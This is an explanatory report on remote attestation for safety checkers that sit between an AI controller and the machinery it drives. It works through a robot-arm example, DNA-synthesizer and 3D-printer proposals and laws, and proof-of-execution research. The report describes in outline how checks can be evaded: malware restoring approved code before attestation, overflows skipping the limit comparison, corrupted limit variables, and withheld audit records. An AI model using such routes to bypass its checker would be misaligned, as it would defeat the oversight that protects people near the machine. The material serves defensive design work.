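# Remote attestation that a safety checker is still present in a device's actuation path

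## What is a safety checker in an actuation path, and what is remote attestation?

A safety checker is the hardware and firmware that examines each command to a machine and passes it to the actuator only if it meets a fixed rule. The actuator is the part that acts on the world, such as a motor, pump, valve or relay. Some AI safety proposals would place a checker between an AI system and the equipment it controls. In one of them, provable contracts, hardware would act only on commands that come with a proof of compliance. Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device sends signed evidence of its own state to a distant party, which uses the evidence to assess the device.

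A safety checker restrains a machine locally, and remote attestation might let a regulator in another country confirm that the restraint is still in force. How far this works depends on exactly what the regulator wants to confirm, and specifying that requires some detail about the machine and the protocol.

### A robot arm and its actuation path

The example throughout is a factory robot arm controlled by an AI system. Real arms have several joints, each with its own motor, but this example covers only the elbow. The controller proposes a motion, such as a turn to 40 degrees at 60 degrees per second. A checker chip compares the proposal with a speed limit, say 90 degrees per second, and a position limit, say 120 degrees to either side of centre. If the proposal is within both limits, the chip forwards it to the motor drive, the electronics that power the motor. Otherwise, the chip drops it.

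Both limits have counterparts in industrial machinery. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes "safely-limited speed" and "safely-limited position", and gives the working range of a robot arm as one use for the position limit. Its definitions come from the IEC's international standard on the functional safety of drives, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016). No single speed is safe on every machine, and a position limit has to allow for the distance the arm travels while it stops. An elbow that brakes evenly from 90 degrees per second to rest in 0.2 seconds still turns 9 degrees, so a monitor meant to keep it within 120 degrees has to trigger braking at 111.

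These existing functions monitor the measured motion and stop the drive when that motion crosses a limit. The arm's checker works earlier, checking each command before the arm carries it out. If the checker rejects a command, cutting the power may be unsafe because, as Werner and colleagues point out, a motor without power coasts, and a load on a vertical axis may fall unless a brake catches it. For the elbow, the better response is probably to keep the motor energised and hold the joint where it is.

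The actuation path is the whole chain from command to physical effect. On the elbow it has these links, in order:

1. The AI controller, which issues the proposed motion as a digital message.
2. The checker, which tests the message against the limits.
3. The checker's output pins, the metal contacts through which an approved command leaves the chip.
4. The wiring from those pins to the input of the motor drive.
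5. The drive's microprocessor, which turns the command into pulse patterns, rapid and precisely timed on-off signals.
6. Six optocouplers, small components that pass the pulses on as light and so keep the delicate electronics electrically separate from the power side.
7. Six pulse amplifiers, which make the pulses strong enough to operate the power switches.
8. The power inverter, whose semiconductor switches turn a direct voltage into a three-phase supply of adjustable voltage and frequency.
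9. The cable from the inverter to the motor.
10. The motor, in which that supply sets up a rotating magnetic field and so a torque.

The microprocessor, optocouplers, amplifiers and inverter together make up the power stage and usually share one housing, the motor drive. Encoders on the motor shaft measure its position and speed and send the readings back to the drive. The encoders are outside the actuation path because no command passes through them.

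Machine-safety engineers draw the boundary a little differently. The standard ISO 13849-1, which Werner and colleagues apply, covers the control chain only as far as the power control element, such as a contactor or valve, and excludes the motor if its failure cannot create a danger. But the motor has to be included when the question is what is driving it.

The optocouplers are a good place to interrupt the chain. If a safety circuit removes their supply voltage, no pulses cross the gap, even while the microprocessor keeps producing them, and without pulses the motor develops no torque. Engineers call this pulse blocking. Werner and colleagues say a working pulse pattern is so intricate that only a complex circuit can generate it, and they rule out interference or a fault in the power unit producing one by chance. Two simultaneous faults in the power unit might jerk the shaft, but they cannot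 start the motor, so an elbow that keeps turning has a working pulse generator.

### Who attests, and to whom

The regulator can't verify the arm's checker just by sending the arm a message asking whether it is in order, because modified software can return the same reply as the original. Coker, Guttman and colleagues (2008), in *Attestation*, define attestation as making a claim about a target's properties by supplying evidence to an appraiser, and measurement as collecting that evidence through direct, local observation. (Measurement now usually has a narrower meaning, a cryptographic hash of firmware or configuration.) The solution is to have the measurement taken and signed by hardware that the software cannot tamper with. On the arm, that hardware is inside the checker chip.

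*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, provides the usual vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document, though people often call it an internet standard. It defines terms and roles but does not prescribe a message format. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, here the checker chip. The verifier judges the evidence; for the arm, this would be a server that the regulator or a contractor runs. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly.

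Birkholz and colleagues name two further roles that matter in practice. A reference value provider supplies the values that an acceptable device should report. For the arm, this would be the company that writes the checker's firmware. The relying party acts on the verifier's verdict, for instance by renewing or suspending the arm's permit. One organisation can hold several roles, so a chip maker that also writes the firmware would be both endorser and reference value provider.

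RFC 9334 includes hazardous physical equipment among its use cases, giving power grids, traffic control and chemical processing as examples, but it assigns the roles differently. Its attester is a device that issues commands, and its relying party is another device, attached to the equipment, that can refuse commands from a sender in a bad state. The arm's relying party is a distant office that handles none of the commands.

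### Attestation on the arm, step by step

The procedure starts in the factory, where the chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the chip. The maker then signs a certificate for the matching public key, and this certificate is the endorsement. A program on an ordinary computer can copy the certificate, which is public, but it can't impersonate the chip because it can't produce signatures that match the public key. The procedure depends on the private key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can forge evidence.

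A chip may well need two private keys, one to prove the device's identity and one to sign attestation reports. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes remote attestation for routers and similar equipment with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a widely used type of security chip. The identity key has to sign whatever number or hash a challenger offers, so an attacker who controls the device's software could get it to sign a fabricated report. The design therefore reserves a separate attestation key for reports that the chip composes itself. The maker issues a certificate for each key, with the same serial number in both, to show that the keys belong to one device.

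Each time the arm powers up, boot code in the chip's read-only memory runs first. It hashes the next piece of software before starting it, that piece hashes the one after, and so on. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 256 bits long in current practice, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. Say the checker has three items to measure: its boot loader (m₁), the checking firmware (m₂) and the table of limits (m₃). A TPM combines them in a register by a rule that Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial, write as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings:

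H₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)

H₂ = H(H₁ ‖ m₂)

H₃ = H(H₂ ‖ m₃)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so only these three items, in this order, lead to H₃. If the factory's owner edits the table to allow 900 degrees per second instead of 90, m₃ changes, and so does H₃. Altered firmware cannot hide the change either, because its hash is in the register before its first instruction runs. This step rules out a hidden change to the code or the limits before start-up, provided the hash function is sound. Researchers have shown how to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash. The older TPM 1.2 chips offer only SHA-1, so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0.

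Nothing measures the first boot code to run. It belongs to the root of trust, the small part of a device that everyone has to assume behaves correctly because no deeper layer can check it.

The verifier requests a report by sending the chip a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs. This prevents replay, in which the owner records a good report, tampers with the firmware and later sends the recording. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce only shows that the chip signed the report after the nonce was created, and that the hashes inside may be much older. If the arm started up on Monday and the verifier asks for a report on Friday, Friday's signature covers hashes measured on Monday.

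The chip now signs the nonce and the register values together. Asokan and Paverd write the response as

r = Sign(SK, c ‖ register values)

where SK is the private attestation key and c is the nonce. The signature rules out alteration on the way, which matters a good deal on the arm. A checker chip is unlikely to have a network connection of its own, so the nonce and the report would both travel through the AI controller, the very component that the checker is there to restrain. The controller can delay the report or discard it. If it changes a single bit, the signature no longer fits.

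Finally, the verifier confirms that the maker's certificate is valid and has not been revoked, checks the signature, and makes sure that the nonce is its own and that the reply came back within the time its policy allows. Then it compares the hashes with the reference values. Fedorkow and colleagues treat a failure at any of these points as a reason not to trust the device. The comparison rules out firmware that is unknown or out of date, but it does not show whether the approved firmware suits the job. If someone approved a limit of 90 degrees per second for an arm that should never exceed 30, every report will still match. The reference values also need protection, since an attacker who can edit the verifier's list can get any firmware accepted.

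*Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) specifies an attestation report for devices built on Arm's security architecture, including the small chips that a checker might use. The report contains the nonce, an identifier for the individual chip's attestation key, another for the hardware design, and a list of software components, each with its hash and the identity of its signer. It also gives the chip's lifecycle state, which shows whether the chip is in a debugging mode where it can no longer protect its root of trust. A verifier should reject reports from a chip in such a mode, even if the hashes match the expected values. A worked example with one software component is 332 bytes, including a 64-byte signature.

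Simpler microcontrollers can follow a variant of the same procedure. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) covers the cheap processors that commonly drive sensors and actuators, some with only a few kilobytes of memory. Such a chip can compute a new hash of its program memory and the challenge each time it is challenged, which takes about a second for 8 kilobytes at 8 megahertz. The result is more recent than a start-up measurement, but it still reflects the code only at the moment of calculation. Evidence that the code ran to completion and produced a particular output, which these researchers call a proof of execution, requires additional hardware.

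### Three claims a regulator may want

A regulator who receives a good report from the arm might conclude that "the checker is fine", which can mean three different things.

**The chip is genuine.** The certificate and the signature over a fresh nonce support this claim. A regulator will usually also want evidence that the answer comes from the particular chip it registered for this arm. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office networks, where a company may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns rather than every healthy laptop of a given make. The regulator therefore needs a register of individual chips as well as the maker's general endorsement.

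**The chip runs the approved checker.** The evidence for this is that the start-up hashes match the reference values. Fedorkow and colleagues describe device identity and software measurement as two interlocking mechanisms. In the case of the arm, matching hashes are of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which device produced them.

**The checker is in the path.** This is the claim that every command reaching the elbow motor has passed through the checker, which we call presence in the path. It concerns how the ten links connect, specifically whether the motor drive receives commands only from this chip's output pins. The speed and position limits protect the people around the arm only as far as this claim holds, because they have no effect on a command that bypasses the checker. The rest of this report covers presence in the path and how someone far away could know of it.

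## Who has proposed remote checks on gated devices, and for which devices?

A gated device is a machine that acts only after a built-in check. Proposals to build such machines, and to let people elsewhere rely on the check, go back at least 25 years. Szabo (2001), in *Proplets*, wanted to "control physical objects with digital protocols". A proplet is a small electromechanical device, with a computer inside, that controls a machine for its owner. It tracks its position and the time, and communicates securely with its owner, with nearby proplets and over a public network. It can look up its owner's public key in a title registry and accept only instructions signed with the matching private key.

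Szabo meant proplets to restrict their owners as well as serve them. An owner could add contracts, called deeds, that later owners cannot remove, and the owners of other property under the same deed could audit the part of the proplet that enforces it. These audits are the nearest thing in the essay to remote attestation, although Szabo does not say what evidence an auditor would receive. One intended use was to limit the use of weapons to narrow, lawful conditions. If tampered with, a proplet would shut down, erase itself or even self-destruct, and its machine could not work without it, which Szabo called entanglement. The scheme has no central regulator, because Szabo regarded any single trusted third party as a security hole.

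### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro applied a similar idea to AI safety in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They note that a mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI system could therefore propose an action with a proof that the action is safe, and simple hardware could check the proof. One existing proof checker is 300 lines of Python.

They define a provable contract as "secure hardware that controls action by checking compliance with a formal specification". The hardware might check a mathematical proof, a cryptographic signature or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For the robot arm, the specification would be the speed and position limits. The checker can compare a single proposed turn with those limits without a proof. A proof becomes useful when the controller submits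 a long program of movements, perhaps with branches that depend on sensor readings, and the checker can't practically work out everything the program might do.

A related mechanism, the provable meta-contract, governs how people create and change other contracts. For the arm, it might require signatures from both the manufacturer and the regulator before anyone could raise the speed limit.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable contracts for sensitive devices, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the processors that run advanced AI and the factories and supply chains behind them. They also list drones, robots and DNA synthesizers. Each device would belong to a network of these contracts, since a network may detect an intrusion that a single device would miss. A device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and a contract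 stating when to warn the network and when to delete its secrets. They would like proofs that such sensors detect every physically possible attack, a contentious goal. They also hope for signed, checkable statements about the state of a physical system. A regulator would want such a statement to confirm that a safety checker is still in the actuation path, but Tegmark and Omohundro list this capability as an open research problem.

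They never discuss how the secure hardware connects to the part that moves. They define "provably compliant hardware" once as hardware whose operation a provable contract governs and once as hardware that provably meets a specification, but neither definition makes clear whether the whole arm or only the checker chip must comply. If the whole arm has to meet the specification, the proof must cover every route by which a command or a current could reach the motor. If only the checker chip has to meet it, the proof can be valid even when the motor takes its commands from somewhere else.

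Tegmark and Omohundro say that a contract would make violations "provably physically impossible", but a proof covers only what its author put into the model. They are aware of this problem and call for a mathematical framework covering hardware "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". The problem is less obvious in their example of a graphics processor that will not run unproven code, because the checking circuit and the circuit it restrains can be on the same chip, whereas on the arm seven links separate the checker from the motor.

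Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* describes the provable contract as a "gatekeeper" between an AI system and the software, hardware or networks it acts on. The contract carries out a proposed action if and only if it has verified the proof. For a machine, the "only if" is the harder condition to meet, because the contract must be present in the machine's actuation path.

Omohundro would run these contracts either on secure hardware or on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain so that nobody has to trust any one of them. A blockchain works well when the product is information, because an untrusted computer can return an answer with a proof that anyone can check. For the arm, a blockchain could record that a movement is approved, but it could not withhold the current from an unapproved one, so some trusted part has to be at the machine itself. Omohundro acknowledges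 that a device in an adversary's possession is much harder to secure than one in a guarded data centre. The arm is the harder case because it stands in its owner's factory.

### A design for DNA synthesizers

The most detailed recent design is for a benchtop DNA synthesizer, which lets a laboratory make DNA on demand instead of ordering it from a company that can screen the order and the customer. In *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, Srimokla and Petrie (2026) expect such machines to be able to make significant portions of viral genomes within a few years. Their design is preliminary, and they report no prototype. They aim to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams with a machine shop, but do not claim to stop a well-resourced state or anyone able to build a synthesizer from scratch.

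The design adds a *guarantee processor* next to the machine's ordinary controller. It does the same job as the arm's checker, but approves a whole run before it starts instead of examining every command. The authorisation exchange goes as follows.

1. **Screening.** The machine has the requested DNA sequence compared with a database of hazards. The guarantee processor can do this itself, in which case it signs a record containing a hash of the sequence and the versions of the screening tool and database. Alternatively, the machine sends hashes that conceal the sequence to an outside service, which signs a statement that they passed.
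2. **Evidence.** The signed result becomes an "evidence-of-safety bundle". Its hashes commit it to one particular sequence, though it does not contain the sequence itself.
3. **Request.** The guarantee processor sends the regulator the bundle, a fresh nonce and the device's ID.
4. **Review.** The regulator verifies the screening evidence. It may also ask for a certificate from the operator's biosafety authority, a one-time code from a hardware key, or an estimate of the machine's location based on how long messages take to reach it and return. Srimokla and Petrie leave the choice among these to policy.
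5. **Signature.** If satisfied, the regulator signs the entire request, including the nonce and the device ID, and sends the signature back.
6. **Comparison.** The guarantee processor checks the signature. It then recomputes the hashes from the sequence that the controller is about to make, and compares them with those in the authorisation. A mismatch stops the run. Without this step, an operator could obtain approval for one sequence and make another.
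7. **Release.** The guarantee processor lets the controller proceed.

This exchange uses many of the same elements as remote attestation, but the nonce goes from the machine to the regulator. The machine generates it to check that the regulator's permission is new. This stops an operator from reusing an old approval, but it gives the regulator little information about the machine's condition.

The request also doesn't include hashes of the firmware on the guarantee processor or the controller. Srimokla and Petrie rely instead on secure boot, which starts only software with a valid signature, and on protection against reinstalling older versions. They write that if those protections fail, the whole authorisation mechanism fails too. When the guarantee processor does the screening, its signature at least gives the regulator some evidence that a genuine processor took part. If an outside service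 does the screening instead, the service signs the evidence, and the paper does not explain how the regulator would confirm the device ID. An attestation report like the arm's would fit naturally into the request and fill much of this gap, though it would cover only firmware.

The regulator also gets a hashed record of every sequence it approves. Srimokla and Petrie consider this record useful for tracing the origin of synthetic DNA. It shows what the machine was allowed to make, which may differ from what it made.

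The third layer of the design, after screening and authorisation, guards against an operator who might reach inside the machine and interfere with the physical process, so that an approved program yields an unapproved product. Checks on the sequence, the screening and the regulator's signature would not reveal this interference, because all three could be genuine. The design therefore includes sealed fluid channels, a tamper-evident enclosure and sensors for the identity and volume of the reagents. Before a run, the guarantee processor commits to a schedule of what each channel should dispense and when. During the run, it compares the schedule with the sensor readings, which each sensor signs separately so that nobody can alter them undetected in transit. If they do not match, the processor halts the run and can destroy the partial product. Srimokla and Petrie say that none of these measures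 is sufficient alone.

They also come closer than Tegmark and Omohundro to requiring that the checker be present in the actuation path. In their proposal, pumps, valves and the controller's main chip should not operate without a valid authorisation, and the reagent cartridges should authenticate themselves only if a working guarantee processor is present. Anyone replacing the guarantee processor would then have to rebuild a substantial part of the machine. This requirement is sensible, but the paper does not specify the circuit that would make a pump or valve require the authorisation, and much of the security would depend on that circuit.

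The monitoring results seem to stay inside the machine. The guarantee processor stops the run if there is an anomaly, but Srimokla and Petrie don't describe any message that would tell the regulator how the run went. The regulator could probably get this information by requiring a signed summary of the last run with each new request. The summary's accuracy would still depend on the sensors and where they are placed.

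Many laboratories keep their equipment off the network for long periods. Their machines could store a few authorisations in advance, each for one sequence and with a strict expiry date, and would stop once these run out. A longer expiry period is more convenient for the laboratory but gives a thief more time to use a stolen machine. The regulator's signing key is another weak point, since anyone who obtained it could approve anything. Srimokla and Petrie suggest requiring signatures from several regulators.

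Much of Srimokla and Petrie's design comes from proposals for governing AI chips. The on-device screening is modelled on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025 for checking policies on AI chips, and the idea of using several signatures comes from Petrie's 2024 proposal for licensing chips offline. Srimokla and Petrie say these methods transfer almost directly to screening and authorisation. They found no direct counterpart for tampering with the physical process, and most of their new work addresses that problem. Designers of a gated robot arm can probably borrow the cryptography from AI chips too, but will have to work out how to secure the path to the motor themselves.

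### Laws on synthesizers

Manufacturers have little reason to add such hardware unless a law or a large customer requires it. Srimokla and Petrie wrote in April 2026 that the United States had no mandatory screening for benchtop synthesizers beyond export controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, says a newer federal policy covers federally funded science. It argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should extend screening to everyone else.

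Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741) on 29 January 2026, and the bill tracker PolicySoup lists it in committee. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules requiring providers, including companies that make and sell benchtop synthesizers, to screen both sequences and customers. Audits and adversarial tests at random intervals would check compliance, and a violation could cost a company up to $750,000 in damages.

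A company that makes DNA to order sees each sequence before shipping, but a company that sells synthesizers does not, because the buyer enters the sequences after the sale. The bill applies the same screening duty to both and leaves the Commerce Department to decide how screening should work inside a machine that someone else owns. It provides for a central mechanism to which providers could submit information about suspicious orders, but it does not require a machine to report on its own state and has no provision on tampering. The Commerce Department might be able to address self-reporting and tampering in its rules, though the bill does not require it to.

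The European Commission proposed the *European Biotech Act* (2025) in December 2025, and it was still before the European Parliament when the Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) described it in April 2026. The law firm White & Case, in *EU Biotech Act*, says the proposal contains screening and reporting obligations for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesis equipment. A reporting obligation need not involve remote attestation, because a manufacturer can report a sale or a suspicious customer without receiving any data from the machine.

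### Laws on 3D printers

Lawmakers have moved faster on 3D printers, which people can use to make untraceable guns. New York acted first, through a budget bill that became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Printers sold there must have software that compares each design with a database of firearm parts and blocks the job if the match is close enough. An expert panel is to recommend the algorithms. The planned start is 2029, but it could be delayed if the panel finds that the technology isn't ready, according to Barros Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

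California followed with Assembly Bill 2047, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (26 September 2026). Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), defines "firearm blocking technology" as hardware, firmware or other integrated measures that can ensure a printer starts no job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and found that it would not produce a firearm. This is very nearly a legal definition of a safety checker, and the words "will not proceed to any print job unless" come close to requiring the checker's presence in the actuation path. But the act imposes this standard on printers at the point of sale, and it contains no duty to resist tampering or to report to anyone after the sale.

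The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill would have made it a crime to knowingly disable or circumvent the blocking technology with intent to manufacture firearms. Lawmakers removed the offence before the final vote. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* noted at the time that the parallel bills in New York, Washington and Colorado had no such offence. It also reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the California provision would effectively criminalise third-party open-source printer firmware.

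Washington's House Bill 2321 instead calls for 3D printers to have blocking features that even users with "significant technical skill" cannot defeat, according to *California's New Bill Requires DOJ-Approved 3D Printers That Report on Themselves*, an online article critical of these bills. That standard is hard to meet on a machine in its owner's home, and meeting it would still give officials no way to confirm that a particular printer's checker was in place.

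California's law may let manufacturers certify their own products through "self-attestation", a company's statement that a make and model meets the standard. From that statement, a regulator knows only what the manufacturer intended to ship. Remote attestation would provide evidence from an individual printer, and could be repeated throughout the printer's life.

Even the sales rule may be years away. From July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM International, a standards body, has published a suitable standard. If the department finds one that shows the technology is feasible, it has 24 months to issue guidance, and the ban on unequipped printers begins a year after that. A standard found at the start of July 2027 could lead to a ban as late as July 2030. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking. If one does appear,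 the department may add its own requirements, which could still include tamper resistance or remote reports.

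## What can attestation show about the checker's own firmware and outputs?

The simplest remote report a regulator could require from a gated device is a signed hash of the checker's installed firmware, which the robot arm's checker chip can already produce. The hash identifies the code in memory but doesn't show that the chip ever ran that code, or that the code produced the speed value now on the output pins. Researchers have developed several ways to supply this evidence on the microcontrollers next to motors, pumps and valves.

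### The gap between checking and use

Suppose malware on the checker chip replaces the approved checking code with a version that allows 300 degrees per second, and the arm runs at that speed all day. When the verifier's nonce arrives, the malware restores the approved code, and the chip computes a correct hash of it. A hash taken at start-up can also mislead the verifier, because malware can alter the code after the chip has measured it. Security engineers call both time-of-check to time-of-use problems.

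Hashing also takes time, and malware that can interrupt the calculation can move into memory the chip has already hashed. The usual defence is to run the calculation without interruption, but the chip can then do nothing else until it finishes, which is a problem when a motor is turning.

SMART, a 2012 design, tried to link the hash to execution by hashing the code and then jumping straight to its first instruction. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) points out that this shows only that the code started. An interrupt could stop it halfway, or a dip in power could reset the chip. Direct memory access (DMA), in which a separate circuit writes to memory without involving the processor, could change the result.

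### Proof of execution

In APEX, their own design published in 2020, the chip instead runs the code first and attests it afterwards. A small circuit beside the processor records whether anything disturbed the run. One round on the arm would go as follows.

1. The verifier sends a nonce and four memory addresses. Two of them mark the first and last instructions of the checking code, and two mark the area where the code will leave its result.
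2. Ordinary software on the chip copies these values into a reserved area of memory and starts the checking code. When the processor reaches the first instruction, the circuit sets a one-bit flag, EXEC, to 1.
3. The checking code runs. The circuit resets EXEC to 0 if an interrupt arrives, if the processor enters the code partway through or leaves it early, if DMA becomes active, or if the chip restarts.
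4. After the last instruction, any outside change to the code, the result, the addresses or the nonce also resets EXEC.
5. A routine in read-only memory computes the proof, and the chip sends it with the result.

The proof is

h = HMAC(KDF(K, c), code, result, settings)

where K is a secret key, c is the nonce, KDF derives a one-time key from the two, and HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key. The settings are the contents of the reserved area, including EXEC, which no software can write. The verifier computes the same formula from the code it approved, the result it received and EXEC = 1, and accepts the proof if the values agree. The regulator's server therefore needs the secret key, and anyone who stole it from the server could forge proofs. The signatures on the arm's ordinary reports don't have this weakness, because the verifier needs only the public key.

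The nonce is in the reserved area so that malware cannot change it without resetting EXEC. Otherwise, malware could run the checking code once and use that run to answer every later request.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the circuit's duties as ten logical conditions. One of them is

**G** { (PC ∈ ER) ∧ irq → ¬EXEC }

which means that at all times, if the processor is inside the checking code (ER) and an interrupt arrives, EXEC is 0. A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed that the circuit meets all ten, along with ten more for the attestation design underneath. This took about three minutes on a desktop computer. A second program proved that the conditions together allow a proof with EXEC at 1 only after a complete, undisturbed run. A written proof then showed that forging the report would require breaking the underlying attestation scheme,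 whose security rests on HMAC.

The verification covers neither the processor, which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues assume follows its specification, nor the program being run. If the checking code has a bug, the device still produces a valid proof. They also assume an adversary who controls the chip's DMA and all its ordinary software, but cannot alter read-only memory, induce hardware faults or extract the key through physical access.

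The prototype adds the design to an MSP430, a simple 16-bit microcontroller, on a reprogrammable chip. Together with the underlying attestation design, it added 44 registers to the original 691 (about 6%) and 302 logic units to the original 1,904 (about 16%). It did not slow the program down, but computing the proof took up to 0.9 seconds for 8 kilobytes at 8 megahertz. The circuit has to be part of the chip, so a checker's manufacturer couldn't add it to an ordinary microcontroller with a firmware update.

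The demonstration was a fire sensor with a buzzer. On the sensor's chip, software controls each output pin by writing to that pin's fixed memory address, called an output register. The alarm function writes 1 to the buzzer's register, waits two seconds and writes 0. A valid proof shows that these instructions ran.

The arm's checker could do the same with the register that feeds the motor drive. The checking code would read a command for 60 degrees per second, compare it with the limit of 90, write 60 to the register and leave a copy in the result area. But the ten conditions don't protect the register, only the result area. After the checking code finished, other software on the chip could write 300 to the register, and EXEC would stay at 1. The verifier could include the register in the result area, but that would protect it only until the chip finished the proof. So the proof shows that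 the checker wrote an approved value, but not whether something later replaced it with an unapproved one.

### When approved code takes the wrong branch

An attacker may be able to bypass the checker's limit without changing or interrupting its code. If the checker has a bug in how it reads commands, an overlong command can overwrite the address the processor returns to after reading it. The processor then skips the comparison with the limit and jumps to the instruction that writes the register. A hash of the code still matches, and APEX can still produce a valid proof because the processor entered at the first instruction and left at the last.

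Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, addressed this by measuring the route the processor takes through the code. They divide a program into blocks that each end in a branch, and hash the blocks in the order they run:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ identifies the block just executed. The arm's checking code has one legitimate route that approves a command and another that rejects it, so the verifier can compute the two expected values in advance. Skipping the comparison produces a third value, which matches neither. Loops would create a different hash for every number of repetitions, so C-FLAT measures each loop separately and reports how often it ran.

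Abera and colleagues tested the method on the control program of a syringe pump, which they moved to a Raspberry Pi. The measuring code ran in TrustZone, an Arm feature that keeps a protected Secure World apart from ordinary software on the same processor. They wrote three attacks:

- The first chained together fragments of existing code to dispense liquid that nobody had requested, and produced an unknown hash.
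- The second changed the variable that holds the dose. The pump repeats a loop in proportion to the dose, so the loop count exposed the change.
- The third altered the table that translates keypad signals, so that the program registered a key that nobody had pressed. The loop counts revealed which key it was, but the verifier had to know that nobody had pressed it.

The second attack would be harder to catch on the arm, because comparing a speed with a limit involves no such loop. If an attacker changes the working copy of the limit from 90 to 900 degrees per second, a command for 500 takes the approval route and produces the normal approval hash. A verifier could detect this only if it also knew the command. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that corrupt data without diverting the program. They assume an adversary who can use any malware but cannot attack the device physically, and they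 require a processor that does not execute data as code.

For the pump, measurement added 1.2 seconds to a dose of half a millilitre, which hardly matters when the dose takes an hour. In a second test on a soldering iron's temperature controller, it added 237 microseconds to each control cycle. If the arm's checker handled a command every millisecond, the same delay would take up nearly a quarter of the time available.

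*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) also covers data, and its main example is a robot arm. The arm's program reads a command from a remote controller and then a message from a sensor. An overlong sensor message overflows into the adjacent memory, where the program stores the command. An attacker can use this to change which operation the arm performs, or to change only the operation's parameters, such as the position the arm moves to. In the second case, the program still follows a normal execution path.

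To catch this, OAT stores a copy of each critical variable in the Secure World whenever the program writes it, and checks the variable against that copy whenever the program reads it. A limit that had changed from 90 to 900 would no longer match. The compiler automatically includes variables that decide a branch, such as the speed limit, and programmers can mark others. OAT also records the route differently, keeping one bit for each two-way branch and the destination address for each indirect jump, and hashing only the return addresses. The verifier can then retrace the route step by step instead of looking up a hash in a list that may be impossibly long.

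Across five embedded programs, OAT slowed operations by 2.7% on average, and its reports averaged 248 bytes. But those operations lasted 2.5 to 10 seconds. Starting and finishing an attestation took about 64 milliseconds, during which an elbow turning at 90 degrees per second moves nearly 6 degrees. OAT is therefore better suited to attesting a whole movement than to attesting each command in a stream.

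Sun and colleagues assume that other defences stop attackers from injecting or altering code, so their adversary is much weaker than the one APEX allows. They found no public exploits for such devices, so they planted vulnerabilities in their own test programs, and the tests show only that the basic mechanism works. OAT also can't detect a value that was wrong to begin with. If the arm's position sensor supplies a false reading, the program stores it and later reads it back unchanged.

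A compromised chip can also withhold the record. In *control-flow auditing*, a newer approach, trusted hardware interrupts the program and sends the record to the verifier. Earlier designs then paused the program until the verifier replied. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) splits the record in two, so that the program can fill one half while the other awaits approval. The trusted hardware has its own serial connection, and if the verifier rejects a record, it can reset the chip, shut it down or install new software. The design assumes an adversary who can compromise any unprotected software and tamper with network messages but cannot attack the hardware.

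If both halves fill up before a reply arrives, the program has to stop. An attacker who blocked the network, or an ordinary fault in the regulator's server, could therefore stop the arm's checker. The arm would then have to hold the elbow still, as it does after a rejected command.

### Proofs and deadlines

APEX's ban on interrupts conflicts with how control software normally works. A motor controller may have to read a position sensor and adjust the current every millisecond. It usually relies on a real-time operating system, which uses regular timer interrupts to switch between tasks so that each meets its deadline. If the checking code must run without interruption, every other task on the chip has to wait, including any that keep the arm safe. But if the operating system can interrupt the checking code, malware in another task can change its data or delay its return.

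*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) resolves this by allowing interruptions and recording them. Its design, PEARTS, uses the microcontroller version of TrustZone, which is available on some Arm Cortex-M processors. *SMARM+* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 22 billion devices with a Cortex-M processor, though many of the older ones lack TrustZone.

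When the operating system interrupts the checking code, trusted code in the Secure World takes over first. It closes off the memory and any output registers that the checking code is using, notes the time, and hands control to the other task. If that task tries to touch something in the closed area, the trusted code logs the attempt and then allows it, because blocking it might make an important task miss its deadline. When the checking code resumes, the trusted code restores its saved position, so that nobody can restart it at a different instruction. The final report carries the signature

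σ = Sign(SK, H(code) ‖ c ‖ E ‖ T ‖ result)

where SK and c are again the private key and the nonce, E is the log of interference and T is the log of interruptions and delays. The verifier accepts the result if the signature and code hash are correct, E is empty and the delays in T are short enough for the job.

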